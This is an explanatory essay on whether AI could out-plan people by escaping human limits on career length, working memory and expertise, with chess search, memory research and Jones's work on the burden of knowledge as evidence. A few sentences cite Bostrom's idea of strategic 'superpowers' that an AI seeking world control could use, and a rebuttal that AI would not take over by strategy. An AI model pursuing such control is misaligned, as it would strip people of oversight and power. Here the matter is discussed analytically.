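# Whether AI can plan further ahead than people by escaping human limits on lifespan, thinking and expertise

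## What is the argument that AI could plan further ahead than people?

Planning means choosing actions now for the sake of their later consequences, usually in a series of steps that build on each other. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, need years to master a field, and have careers of a few decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a system without these limits could plan much further ahead than people do, in science, business, politics or war. Others reply that the world becomes unpredictable long before human limits matter, so the extra capacity would help little. Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains.

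The seven directors of an imagined drug company must decide which diseases its laboratories will work on for the next ten years. Most of them are in their late fifties and will have retired before anyone knows whether they chose well. This gives them less reason to care about year ten and makes them less likely to be blamed for a bad choice. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who predict that human-level AI is twenty years away. Twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

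The directors also cannot think through every sequence of choices in front of them. Suppose that once a year the company can take one of five courses: continue, expand, cut back, switch to another disease, or buy in someone else's drug. Over ten years that makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences, not counting what rivals and regulators might do. In practice the board compares three or four scenarios for the decade. Bostrom uses the same arithmetic to explain why early AI programs failed on harder problems. With five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by trying all 3,125 combinations, but a fifty-line proof has about 8.9 × 10³⁴ combinations, more than any supercomputer could try. Humans and machines therefore face the same difficulty, and both get around it mainly by knowing which sequences to ignore.

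The directors get little practice at knowing what to ignore, which is a large part of expertise. Someone who joins the board at thirty and leaves at sixty-five can see only three ten-year programmes through. They can learn very little from three results, especially when one lucky compound can make a bad strategy look good.

Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, defines expertise as the ability to predict which actions most effectively further one's goals in a given field. Much of that ability is recognition. Sotala retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was oddly hot and quiet and barely reacted to water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he had not known was there. He had noticed that the fire was unlike the kitchen fires he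 knew, without working out what the danger was. A career is long enough to learn from many kitchen fires, but not from many ten-year research programmes.

An AI in the directors' place would count as an agent under the definition Sotala takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Such an agent acts in steps, choosing an action at each one and receiving an observation and a reward in return. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, attribute a goal to an agent when the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal. Saying that an AI has a goal need not imply anything about what it feels or wants.

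### Four meanings of "horizon"

People who discuss how far ahead an AI can plan often use "horizon" for largely unrelated quantities, four of which matter here.

| Term | Meaning | In the drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How far into the future a planner chooses actions for the sake of their consequences | Ten years |
| Search depth | How many successive moves or events a planner works through before judging the result | Perhaps three: our trial succeeds, a rival answers, prices fall |
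| Forecast horizon | How far ahead predictions still beat a simple baseline, such as the long-run average | Long for the number of elderly patients, short for rivals' discoveries |
| Task time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate | Applies only to an AI assistant: perhaps a day's worth of literature review |

The board has a long planning horizon but looks only a few moves ahead. A chess engine works through long lines of moves and counter-moves, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Barak and Edelman therefore class winning at chess as a short-term goal, though they note that the only explanation for a good queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of possible replies. By their standard, a drug company that wanted to maximise its market value over the next decade would have a long-term goal, however few moves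 its directors looked ahead.

A forecast horizon is always specific to a question. The company can estimate fairly well how many people over seventy there will be in ten years, since they are all over sixty today. It can't predict nearly as well which rival laboratory will have the better drug by then. On that question its plan runs well past its forecast horizon, which is not necessarily foolish, because a plan can extend beyond what the planner can predict if it leaves room for later decisions. For example, the board can fund two approaches and drop one when the trial results arrive.

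Task time horizon is probably the easiest of these terms to misread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to track their progress. It measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the consequences take to arrive. If an AI assistant drafts the drug company's ten-year budget in a few minutes, and an accountant would need two days, the task counts as two days long even though the plan covers ten years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, mentions a project that moved a 500,000-line body of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is a great deal of work, but it involves no distant future, because someone can check whether the new program runs as soon as it is finished. A rising task time horizon is therefore not, on its own, evidence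 that AI systems can choose well for the distant future.

### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions of three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". In the drug company, a speed superintelligence might fit a year of board meetings into an afternoon, while a collective one could put a separate copy to work on each of a thousand possible decades. A quality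 superintelligence is harder to illustrate, almost by definition, but it might see a connection between two diseases that no committee of people would find.

Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that could matter to an AI seeking control of the world, including "strategizing". *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) paraphrases the abilities involved as strategic planning, forecasting and analysis to improve the chances of achieving distant goals. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so merely planning better than seven directors would not qualify.

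Sotala asks how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily. He uses research on human experts to examine how an AI might improve on their ability to recognize patterns and mentally simulate events. He concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence because there is no evidence that people are already close to those limits.

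Barak and Edelman deny that AI's great advantage over people would be in long-term strategy. They argue that the returns to processing more information diminish as the horizon lengthens, and that the AI's human opponents would have AI tools of their own. They do expect AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields, including software engineering, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that pursues strategies over years.

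### Five assumptions

The argument that AI could plan further ahead than people rests on five assumptions. All five must hold for its strong form, in which AI systems plan much further ahead than the people and organisations around them and benefit from doing so.

1. Human limits are what keeps human plans short. The drug company's directors have short careers, crowded minds and little practice, but they also have shareholders who may want a return within three years, and they work in a science that nobody fully understands. If the shareholders are the real constraint, an AI director who answered to the same shareholders would choose the same cautious programme. The assumption needs evidence that people plan further ahead when their personal limits loosen.

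2. An AI would lack those limits. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting this. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and a digital mind could have better memory and longer-lasting parts, make copies of itself and perhaps share memories between them. The computing power behind AI is also growing fast. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, at roughly tenfold a year. They get there by multiplying improvements in chips (1.5 times a year), in spending (2.5 times) and in algorithms (3 times), and they stress that each factor is uncertain. Set against the branching decisions of the drug company, though, tenfold is less than it sounds. With five options at every step, ten times the computing power extends an exhaustive search by about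 1.4 steps. Raw speed will not carry this assumption very far unless the AI also has better judgement about which branches to skip. Designers could also decide to keep some limits in place: *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes restricting a system's memory and processing speed for the sake of safety.

3. More experience would become more expertise. Practice alone does not guarantee this. Sotala stresses that skill grows only where people get feedback good enough to correct them, and he cites a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters are among the professions that perform well, while stockbrokers and personnel selectors are among those that perform badly. An AI that never retired could sit through thirty ten-year programmes instead of three. A thousand copies could follow a thousand programmes at once and pool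 what they learned, which sounds like a much better education, except that each programme would still take ten years to give its verdict, and by then the science might have moved on.

4. The world is predictable or steerable enough to reward longer plans. Sotala summarises the contrary view, which he finds in two earlier writers, Anderson and Lawrence: an unpredictable environment forces a planner to spend exponentially more resources on evaluating a vastly increasing number of possibilities, so past a certain point more intelligence buys little. "Steerable" belongs in the assumption because a powerful planner can sometimes bring about an outcome that it could not have predicted. The drug company does not know which rival will succeed, but with enough money it can buy the one that does. Whether intelligence brings that kind of power is a separate dispute. The computer scientist Ernest Davis,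 whose review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom, as Davis reads him, compares a future machine's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's.

5. The advantage would survive against institutions and against people using AI tools. Hardly anyone plans for ten years alone. A company outlives its directors, keeps records of what they learned and divides the thinking among specialists, so it already escapes some of the limits that bind each of them. A fair comparison therefore sets the AI against a whole organisation, and one with AI systems of its own. Institutions can also hold an AI back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that once AI research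 effort matches that of human researchers it could keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends, while global research effort now grows by less than 5%. Yet the same paper names drug development among the fields where progress would be less explosive, because the experiments are slow or expensive, and it expects the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to go on holding up important decisions. The AI director would still have to wait for the trials.

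## How many steps ahead can a person think?

Looking ahead is hard because the possibilities multiply. A planner who has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead faces bᵈ lines, or complete sequences of choices. The drug company's ten yearly decisions, with five options each, give 5¹⁰ lines. Chess is the usual example because its rules fix the options exactly and psychologists have studied its players since the 1940s.

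A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Chess programmers call one move by one player a half-move. Looking four half-moves ahead (my move, your reply, my next move, your next reply) means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, possible sequences. Someone who spent a second on each would need more than seventeen days without sleep. A thousandfold increase in computing power would extend this search by slightly less than two half-moves, because two more half-moves multiply the number of sequences by 35², or 1,225.

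Programs do better by pruning, which means dropping a branch without examining all of it. The classic method, alpha-beta pruning, drops only branches that cannot change the decision. Suppose a player has worked out that moving her bishop leads to a level game at worst. She then considers moving her knight and finds one reply that wins her queen. She can stop examining the knight move, because it is already worse than the bishop move, whatever the opponent's other replies are.

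How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only about 2b^(d/2) lines, so it can look roughly twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. The saving almost disappears if it always tries the best move last.

| Half-moves ahead | All lines (b = 35) | Lines with ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
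| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | about 3 million |

With ideal pruning, a thousandfold increase in computing adds about four half-moves in chess, but ideal pruning requires knowing the best move in advance, which no program does. Modern chess programs also skip moves that merely look bad, which lets them search much deeper at some risk of missing a good one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years and would add only two to four half-moves in chess.

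### What people can hold in mind

People cannot examine anything like 1.5 million lines, partly because they can hold and manipulate only a few items in working memory at once. The psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous in 1956, although he was more careful about it than many people who cite him. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can tell apart about six or seven categories and immediately recall about that many items.

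In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for a lower figure, about four. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Miller's seven includes help from long-term memory. When experimenters minimise that help and stop people from grouping items, the span falls to between three and five.

Grouping matters because people remember in chunks, which are familiar patterns that a person stores and recalls as one item. In *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) point out that chunks can contain other chunks. For example, strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan asked people to remember either single words or pairs of words they had learned to associate.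 When participants were prevented from rehearsing silently, they recalled about three chunks in both cases. Knowing the pairs therefore let people remember about twice as many words with the same memory capacity.

A planner has to imagine events unfolding as well as hold a list in mind. Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to use about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who predicted how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and the foreign exchange rate) and a few transitions, and he was fairly accurate. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation and mostly followed their ideological leanings. Klein speculated that working memory sets the limit. His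 figures describe what people tend to do rather than the most they could manage.

*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) suggests that the limit can be even tighter. As the Harvard Gazette (2025) describes it, some participants watched an animated ball bounce around a court and then vanish, others watched two balls bouncing at different rhythms, and all had to continue the motion in their heads. Participants' estimates matched the true course of a single ball, but they seem to have moved two balls one after the other. Balaban and Ullman conclude that people can probably move only one object at a time in their imagination. An earlier version of the study, *The capacity limits of mental simulation*, covers nine experiments with 313 participants, with all hypotheses and methods registered in advance.

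People can follow a handful of moving objects they can see, but far fewer when the objects are out of sight. It is unclear how much this matters for strategy. A director considering how a rival will respond to a price cut can work through the consequences one at a time in words, without picturing moving objects. This is harder when several things change at once and affect each other, as prices, rivals' plans and regulations do.

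### How people cut the tree down

Because people can follow so few lines, it matters a lot which ones they abandon. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had to plan between two and eight moves to earn as much as possible, so the longest problems had 256 possible sequences. Some moves lost a large amount, which was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. Sometimes the next move could win 140.

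Volunteers tended to stop exploring a branch as soon as it reached the large loss. This shortcut was sensible for the group facing a loss of 140, since an equally good route always avoided the loss. The group facing a loss of 70 pruned just as much, even though this meant missing routes where they could take the loss, collect the 140 and end up 70 ahead. Huys and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices and estimated separately how likely that person was to stop searching after a large loss and after any other move. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimate was higher after a large loss.

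The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not explain the result, because the evidence for pruning remained after Huys and colleagues allowed for it. In a three-move problem, people would accept an immediate loss of 70 to reach the reward behind it, yet they tended to avoid the same sequence of moves when it came at the end of a five-move problem. Pruning harmed their decisions most when the tree of possible moves was large.

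Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this human shortcut can discard the best line. It would discard the kind of plan that loses money for several years before it pays off, and most drug programmes follow that pattern. The experiment doesn't establish that boards reject good programmes for this reason, because the volunteers were mostly young, the sums were small, and a company has accountants to add up the gains and losses over the whole plan. But it does show that people's plans can fall short of what they are able to think through, because of where they choose to stop.

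### How experts look further

One way people can get around the limit is by grouping several items into a chunk and remembering it as one item. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but most of that advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The advantage came mostly from knowing thousands of arrangements that occur in games, which let the master remember several pieces as one chunk.

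Sequences of moves can be grouped the same way. If a player knows a standard exchange of five half-moves as one unit, four such units cover twenty half-moves. This extends a single line but doesn't cover the alternatives to it, so the player also needs to know which moves deserve attention. Someone who considers only three moves at each turn has 81 lines to examine at four half-moves, compared with 1.5 million for someone who considers all 35. If that player could examine 1.5 million lines, they would see almost thirteen half-moves ahead.

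Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts win mainly because they recognise patterns or because they search further. The most careful recent measurement of how far ahead people plan is in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places within this dispute. Earlier researchers had struggled to estimate how deeply chess players search, because chess is too complicated to model each player's choices precisely. Simpler laboratory tasks are easy to model but leave no room to plan far ahead.

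Van Opheusden and colleagues used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

They then built a computer model designed to choose moves as a person would. It gives each position a quick score by counting features such as three pieces in a row. Next it extends the most promising line, scores the new positions and repeats, ignoring branches that score badly. The model also makes random errors and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a distracted person would. The researchers adjusted the model's settings until its moves resembled one person's, which let them estimate how far ahead that person was looking. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's tree, counting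 each player's moves separately, so this depth is also measured in half-moves.

An estimate like this depends on the model's accuracy, which the researchers tested in several ways. When 40 people played each other on a board with 36 squares, the model predicted their exact move 40.8% of the time. Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from human play and were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tracked the eyes of ten players, who looked at squares similar to those the model searched.

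In a test of the effect of practice, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a half-move per session, from a little over five half-moves to about six. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, so they could expect to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at judging how good a position was. Among 1,000 people who had played at least a hundred games on a phone app, depth also rose, by a little under one half-move, but these players did get better at judging positions.

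Practice does make people look further ahead, but the gain is small, and making fewer oversights contributed at least as much to their success. The absolute depths are less certain than the increase. Players reported looking less far ahead than the model estimated, and earlier studies had found lower numbers. The researchers explain that their model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled, and that a depth of six means a definite plan for the first few moves and a vague one after that. A version that stops when further search is unlikely to change its choice gives lower depths, but depth still increases with skill.

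The study does not settle the dispute over patterns and search, since each seems to help the other. In a memory test, better players also reconstructed the game's important features more accurately. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognizing patterns quickly lets a player judge more positions in the same time, which leaves more time for looking ahead. They expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess, where many important features are far from obvious and take years to learn.

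A deeper search does not necessarily produce a better plan. Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they searched further but did not play any better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching further.

### Where machines have no such limit

A person might gain one half-move from a week or so of practice, but computers can look much further ahead when the problem is small enough. Chess endgame tables give the result of perfect play, and a move that achieves it, for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. Some of the forced wins are hundreds of moves long. Strong players can step through such a win on a screen, but no person can follow the plan, and for long stretches the winning side appears to make no progress.

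Programmers build the tables backwards from checkmate, because a computer could not find these wins by looking hundreds of moves ahead. Even with only ten legal moves at each turn, a win of 300 moves by each side lies among 10⁶⁰⁰ lines. The programmers start with every position that is already checkmate and mark each position from which a player can reach one of these in a single move. Then they mark the positions in which every legal move allows the opponent to do that, and they repeat the process until they find no new positions. When a program later plays the endgame, it looks up the answer and doesn't need to search.

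The method works because many lines pass through the same positions, and the programmers store positions rather than lines. Seven pieces can be arranged on a board in far fewer ways than they can be moved around it. Machines have no limit like working memory in these endgames, but the number of positions still limits them. An additional piece can stand on any empty square, which multiplies the number of positions by several dozen for each kind of piece, and the full game with 32 pieces remains far out of reach.

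Three features of chess make the tables possible. The rules are completely known, so the five-hundredth step of a calculation is as certain as the first. Both players can see the whole board. A computer can also replay any position as often as needed, with little expense and no real-world harm.

The drug company's directors, by contrast, can't see their rivals' laboratories, they can't rerun the decade with a different choice in year two, and nobody has written down the rules by which regulators, patients and competitors behave. Imperfect rules alone are enough to make a very long chain of predictions unreliable. If a model of the business predicted each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get a chain of 600 steps entirely right about once in four hundred attempts. The directors' position also never repeats exactly, so they couldn't fill in a table even if they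 had somewhere to store it. Van Opheusden and colleagues note a related limit of their own model, which applies only to two-player games without chance.

### Do paper, software and teams already remove the limit?

The experiments mostly test one person thinking alone, but the directors have records, spreadsheets and specialists to help them. An ordinary computer could list and score all 9,765,625 of the drug company's sequences in seconds, and no director would need to remember more than a few of them. Sotala notes that computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables. Companies also build modern aircraft even though, as he observes, the design is too complex for any single person to comprehend.

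This objection is largely right about storage and calculation. A small working memory does not stop a company from recording a long plan or working out what follows from the plan's assumptions. It probably isn't why the directors stop at ten years either, since a person who can hold only four items in mind can draw up a spreadsheet with twenty columns as easily as one with ten.

Tools help less with deciding what to put in the spreadsheet. Someone has to think that a rival might switch to the same disease before anyone can assign that a probability. If the switch matters only in combination with a regulatory change on another page, someone must have both in mind at once to notice. Two specialists who each know half of the problem may never have the conversation that would reveal the connection.

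Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that scored participants from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. Teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. This gain is useful but well short of what one might hope for from pooling several minds. Sotala suspects that teams did not do better because members had to read much of the same material and could share what they knew only as fast as they could write and read. An AI might run many streams of attention at once, each investigating a different part of the question and feeding a common model, which would give it an advantage over teams as well as individuals. Sotala offers no test of this proposal.

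Extra memory chips alone would not produce that advantage. Sotala points out that human working memory is unlike a computer's memory, because differences between people may partly reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. Giving a simulated brain more storage would not improve that ability. The four-in-a-row players who had more time searched further but also overlooked more, and an AI with an enormous memory and poor judgement about what matters could have a similar problem.

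Sotala draws a more hopeful lesson from the professor who predicted the Polish economy. If three variables did so much better than two, a slightly larger model might be much more accurate. One professor is thin evidence for this, and he presumably knew more about economies than the people who named two variables. His main error was expecting the Polish government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised, when it turned out to be more cautious. He could easily have written down a fourth variable, but he didn't know he needed it.

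## How much expertise can one working life hold?

A planner who doesn't know which variables matter can learn many of them from earlier work, but this takes years, and each generation has more to learn than the last. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that this growing burden slows innovation. A company can buy a laboratory quickly, but each of its chemists has to learn chemistry from nothing, at a limited rate.

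As knowledge grows, people who want to discover something new can study for longer or learn a narrower part of their field. In Jones's model they do both. He pictures the knowledge behind a field, such as drugs or aircraft, as a circle. The depth of the field, D, is the total amount there is to know, and a person's breadth, b, is the share of the circle they learn. Each person therefore learns b × D units of knowledge. A new product needs all the knowledge in the circle, so it takes a team of at least 1/b people, rounded up.

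Suppose a field contains 100 units of knowledge and a chemist learns 50 of them. Her breadth is one half, and two people can cover the field. A generation later, the field contains 200 units. Her successor studies for longer and learns 60, but that is only three tenths of the field, so a project that draws on the whole field now takes four people, each of whom understands a smaller part of it than the first chemist would have.

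Jones then assumes that people with broader knowledge have more ideas, because they have more facts and methods to combine. Narrower people therefore contribute less each, and an economy needs more of them to keep growing at the same rate. If we set aside duplicated work and any other reason why ideas might become easier or harder to find, his formula for the steady growth rate of productivity, g, reduces to

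g = n / (1 + k)

where n is the yearly growth in the number of researchers and k is the percentage by which narrowing reduces a researcher's output for every 1% rise in productivity. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and narrowing costs nothing, productivity also grows by 2% a year. If k is 1, productivity grows by only 1%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, steady growth would stop as well. Jones offers this as a reason why productivity growth did not speed up in the twentieth century despite an enormous expansion of research.

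### What inventors' careers look like

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined.

To gauge specialisation, he measured how often inventors who worked alone switched to a different technological class for their next patent. They switched a little over half the time, and the probability of switching fell by about three percentage points a decade, or roughly 6% of its average level. He left out inventors who worked in teams because a narrow specialist can appear on patents in several fields by working with different colleagues.

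His evidence on age is weaker. Patents don't record birth dates, so Jones took them from a public website, where he could match only about 7.5% of American inventors. Most of these had at least one patent that they had not yet assigned to an employer, which makes them unusual. His records of names began in 1975, so he also had to guess who was inventing for the first time. He therefore counted only people who first appeared after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Among these 6,541 people, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The total rise was less than one year over the period he could observe, though the trend held when he adjusted for the type of technology, the size of the team and who owned the patent.

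Surprisingly, Jones found that people in fields with more to learn do not start inventing later. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Jones attributes this to how people choose careers. If a field demanded many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would earn more because they had less competition. This would continue until the fields were equally attractive, at which point people in all of them would study for about as long and those in fields with more to learn would specialise more. Average team size did differ between categories, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs, the highest, so the drug company's directors are choosing between programmes that none of their scientists fully understands.

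### Great discoveries come later

In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones studied 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and 286 inventors from two histories of technology. He recorded their ages when they did the work, which laureates often did long before they won the prize. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight when he compared people in the same field who were born in the same country.

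The population also grew older over the century, and a country with more fifty-year-old scientists will have more discoveries by fifty-year-olds even if nothing else changes. Jones used American census data to separate this effect from changes in when people do their best work. He attributes about three of the eight years to the ageing population and the other five to a later start. He estimates that great American innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for it later in life, and he calculates that the potential output of a whole career fell by about 30%.

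Over the same century, a typical research worker's contribution to productivity fell by roughly 70%. Jones says that shorter careers could account for nearly half of this fall. They would reduce the contribution by 30%, to 70% of its old level. Other causes would have to reduce it the rest of the way, to 30%, by making researchers produce less during the years they work.

Jones used the world wars to test whether training itself causes the delay. Some future laureates had finished their first degree but not their doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They were about two years older than others when they completed the doctorate, which suggests they had to make up the training they missed. Those whose training the Second World War interrupted also did their great work two to three years later, but Jones found little such effect for the First.

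Individuals differ widely from these averages. In Jones's data, about 14% of the great achievements came after age 50 and 7% at 26 or younger. A later review, *Age and scientific genius* (Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, 2014), confirms that the average age has risen substantially since the early twentieth century, but stresses that some scientists still do pioneering work much earlier or later than others.

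### Does knowledge really pile up?

Critics object that new theories can make old knowledge unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent years learning Ptolemy's system, in which planets moved on circles attached to other circles. A student who begins with Kepler's ellipses can skip all of it and make better predictions. If this happened often enough, knowledge could grow without becoming harder to learn.

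Jones accepts that a scientific revolution can let people reach the frontier sooner, and his own data include an example. In physics, the age at which laureates did their great work fell in the early twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s and then began to rise. The fall coincided with the arrival of quantum mechanics, when young physicists could reach the frontier quickly because so much of the older theory had failed. The laureates' age at doctorate followed a similar path. The other fields show no such dip, so Jones infers that such revolutions are rare. That inference depends on his assumption that age reflects how much there is to learn, which is part of what the critics dispute.

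A new theory also rarely replaces everything before it. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics because it works well for most purposes. And whoever replaces a theory usually has to know it well enough to see where it fails, so it is mostly later generations who have less to learn.

Another objection is that tools let people benefit from specialised knowledge without having to learn it or bring the specialists into their team. A software developer can build a new product without knowing how to make a processor, and a biologist can use an electron microscope that she could never design. This weakens the link between narrower training and lower output, which Jones builds into his model but does not measure directly. Tools do not help much with the directors' problem, though, because someone still has to decide which disease to work on, even with a machine that can screen a million compounds.

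In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation*, Westover (2026) suggests that institutions could be responsible for the rising ages. Universities may demand longer training because so many people now hold doctorates that the degree alone no longer sets a candidate apart. Westover points out that doctoral programmes in many fields take much longer in the United States than in Europe, although researchers in both places work at the same frontier. Young scientists may also stay in training to collect the publications that employers expect. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it understates how much Jones did to measure specialisation because it treats his two papers as versions of one. The comparison of doctorates is still a good one, because the amount of knowledge cannot explain why training takes longer in one place than another when students in both need to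 learn the same things.

Jones's observations hold up better against these objections than his explanation does. Teams have grown and solo inventors have become more specialised, and both trends hold across companies, governments and independent inventors, for whom university hiring rules should matter less. The age of great achievement has also risen in two separately compiled groups, laureates and inventors. It is much less certain how much of the later start comes from the growth of knowledge and how much from institutions. The combination of trends supports Jones's explanation, since people who trained for longer only to satisfy employers would have no obvious reason to become more specialised. But nobody has shown that the burden of knowledge accounts for most of the fall in output per researcher.

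The later start, whatever its cause, leaves a long-range planner fewer years to learn from their own decisions. Someone who begins work at 31 instead of 23 and retires at 65 has 34 years instead of 42. Whether they learn anything in those years depends on the kind of decisions they make.

### Why years of practice are not enough

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experienced people's judgement deserves trust. They had reason to expect to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying remarkably good experts, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing that confident professionals are often wrong.

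Fire commanders usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and used it unless they saw a problem. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare at least two. The commanders' approach worked because they had built up a store of familiar situations over more than ten years. Similarly, some nurses who cared for premature babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and found that they were responding to real signs, including several that had not yet appeared in medical or nursing textbooks.

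Kahneman had a very different early experience as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school later indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

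Other research supports his suspicion. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no information that the clinician lacked, but it was more consistent, always giving the same diagnosis for the same test results.

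Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed about most of this. They concluded that an expert's intuition is likely to be good if the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Psychologists call a field a high-validity domain if what a person can observe is stably related to what happens later. Firefighting is one, because heat, noise and smoke depend on where the fire is. The army interviews Kahneman conducted apparently did not meet this standard.

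Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people need immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A stock picker who learns every evening how her shares have done gets fast feedback, but it teaches her little if most of the daily movement is chance, and a lucky month may teach her the wrong thing.

Differences between professions fit this account fairly well. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied judgements about human behaviour, while those who admired them had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change. Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well, which Sotala reproduces,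 includes livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. His list of professions in which they perform badly includes psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, student admissions staff and intelligence analysts.

The list is more than thirty years old, and it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of the subject matter, because people who judge other people also tend to get worse feedback. A parole officer eventually finds out which released prisoners commit new crimes, but she never learns what those she didn't release would have done. Admissions staff have the same problem with the applicants they reject, and the drug company's directors have it with the diseases they decide not to work on.

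| | Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Choosing a ten-year drug programme |
|---|---|---|
| How often the task comes up | Every day | Every few years |
| When the result arrives | The next day | After about ten years |
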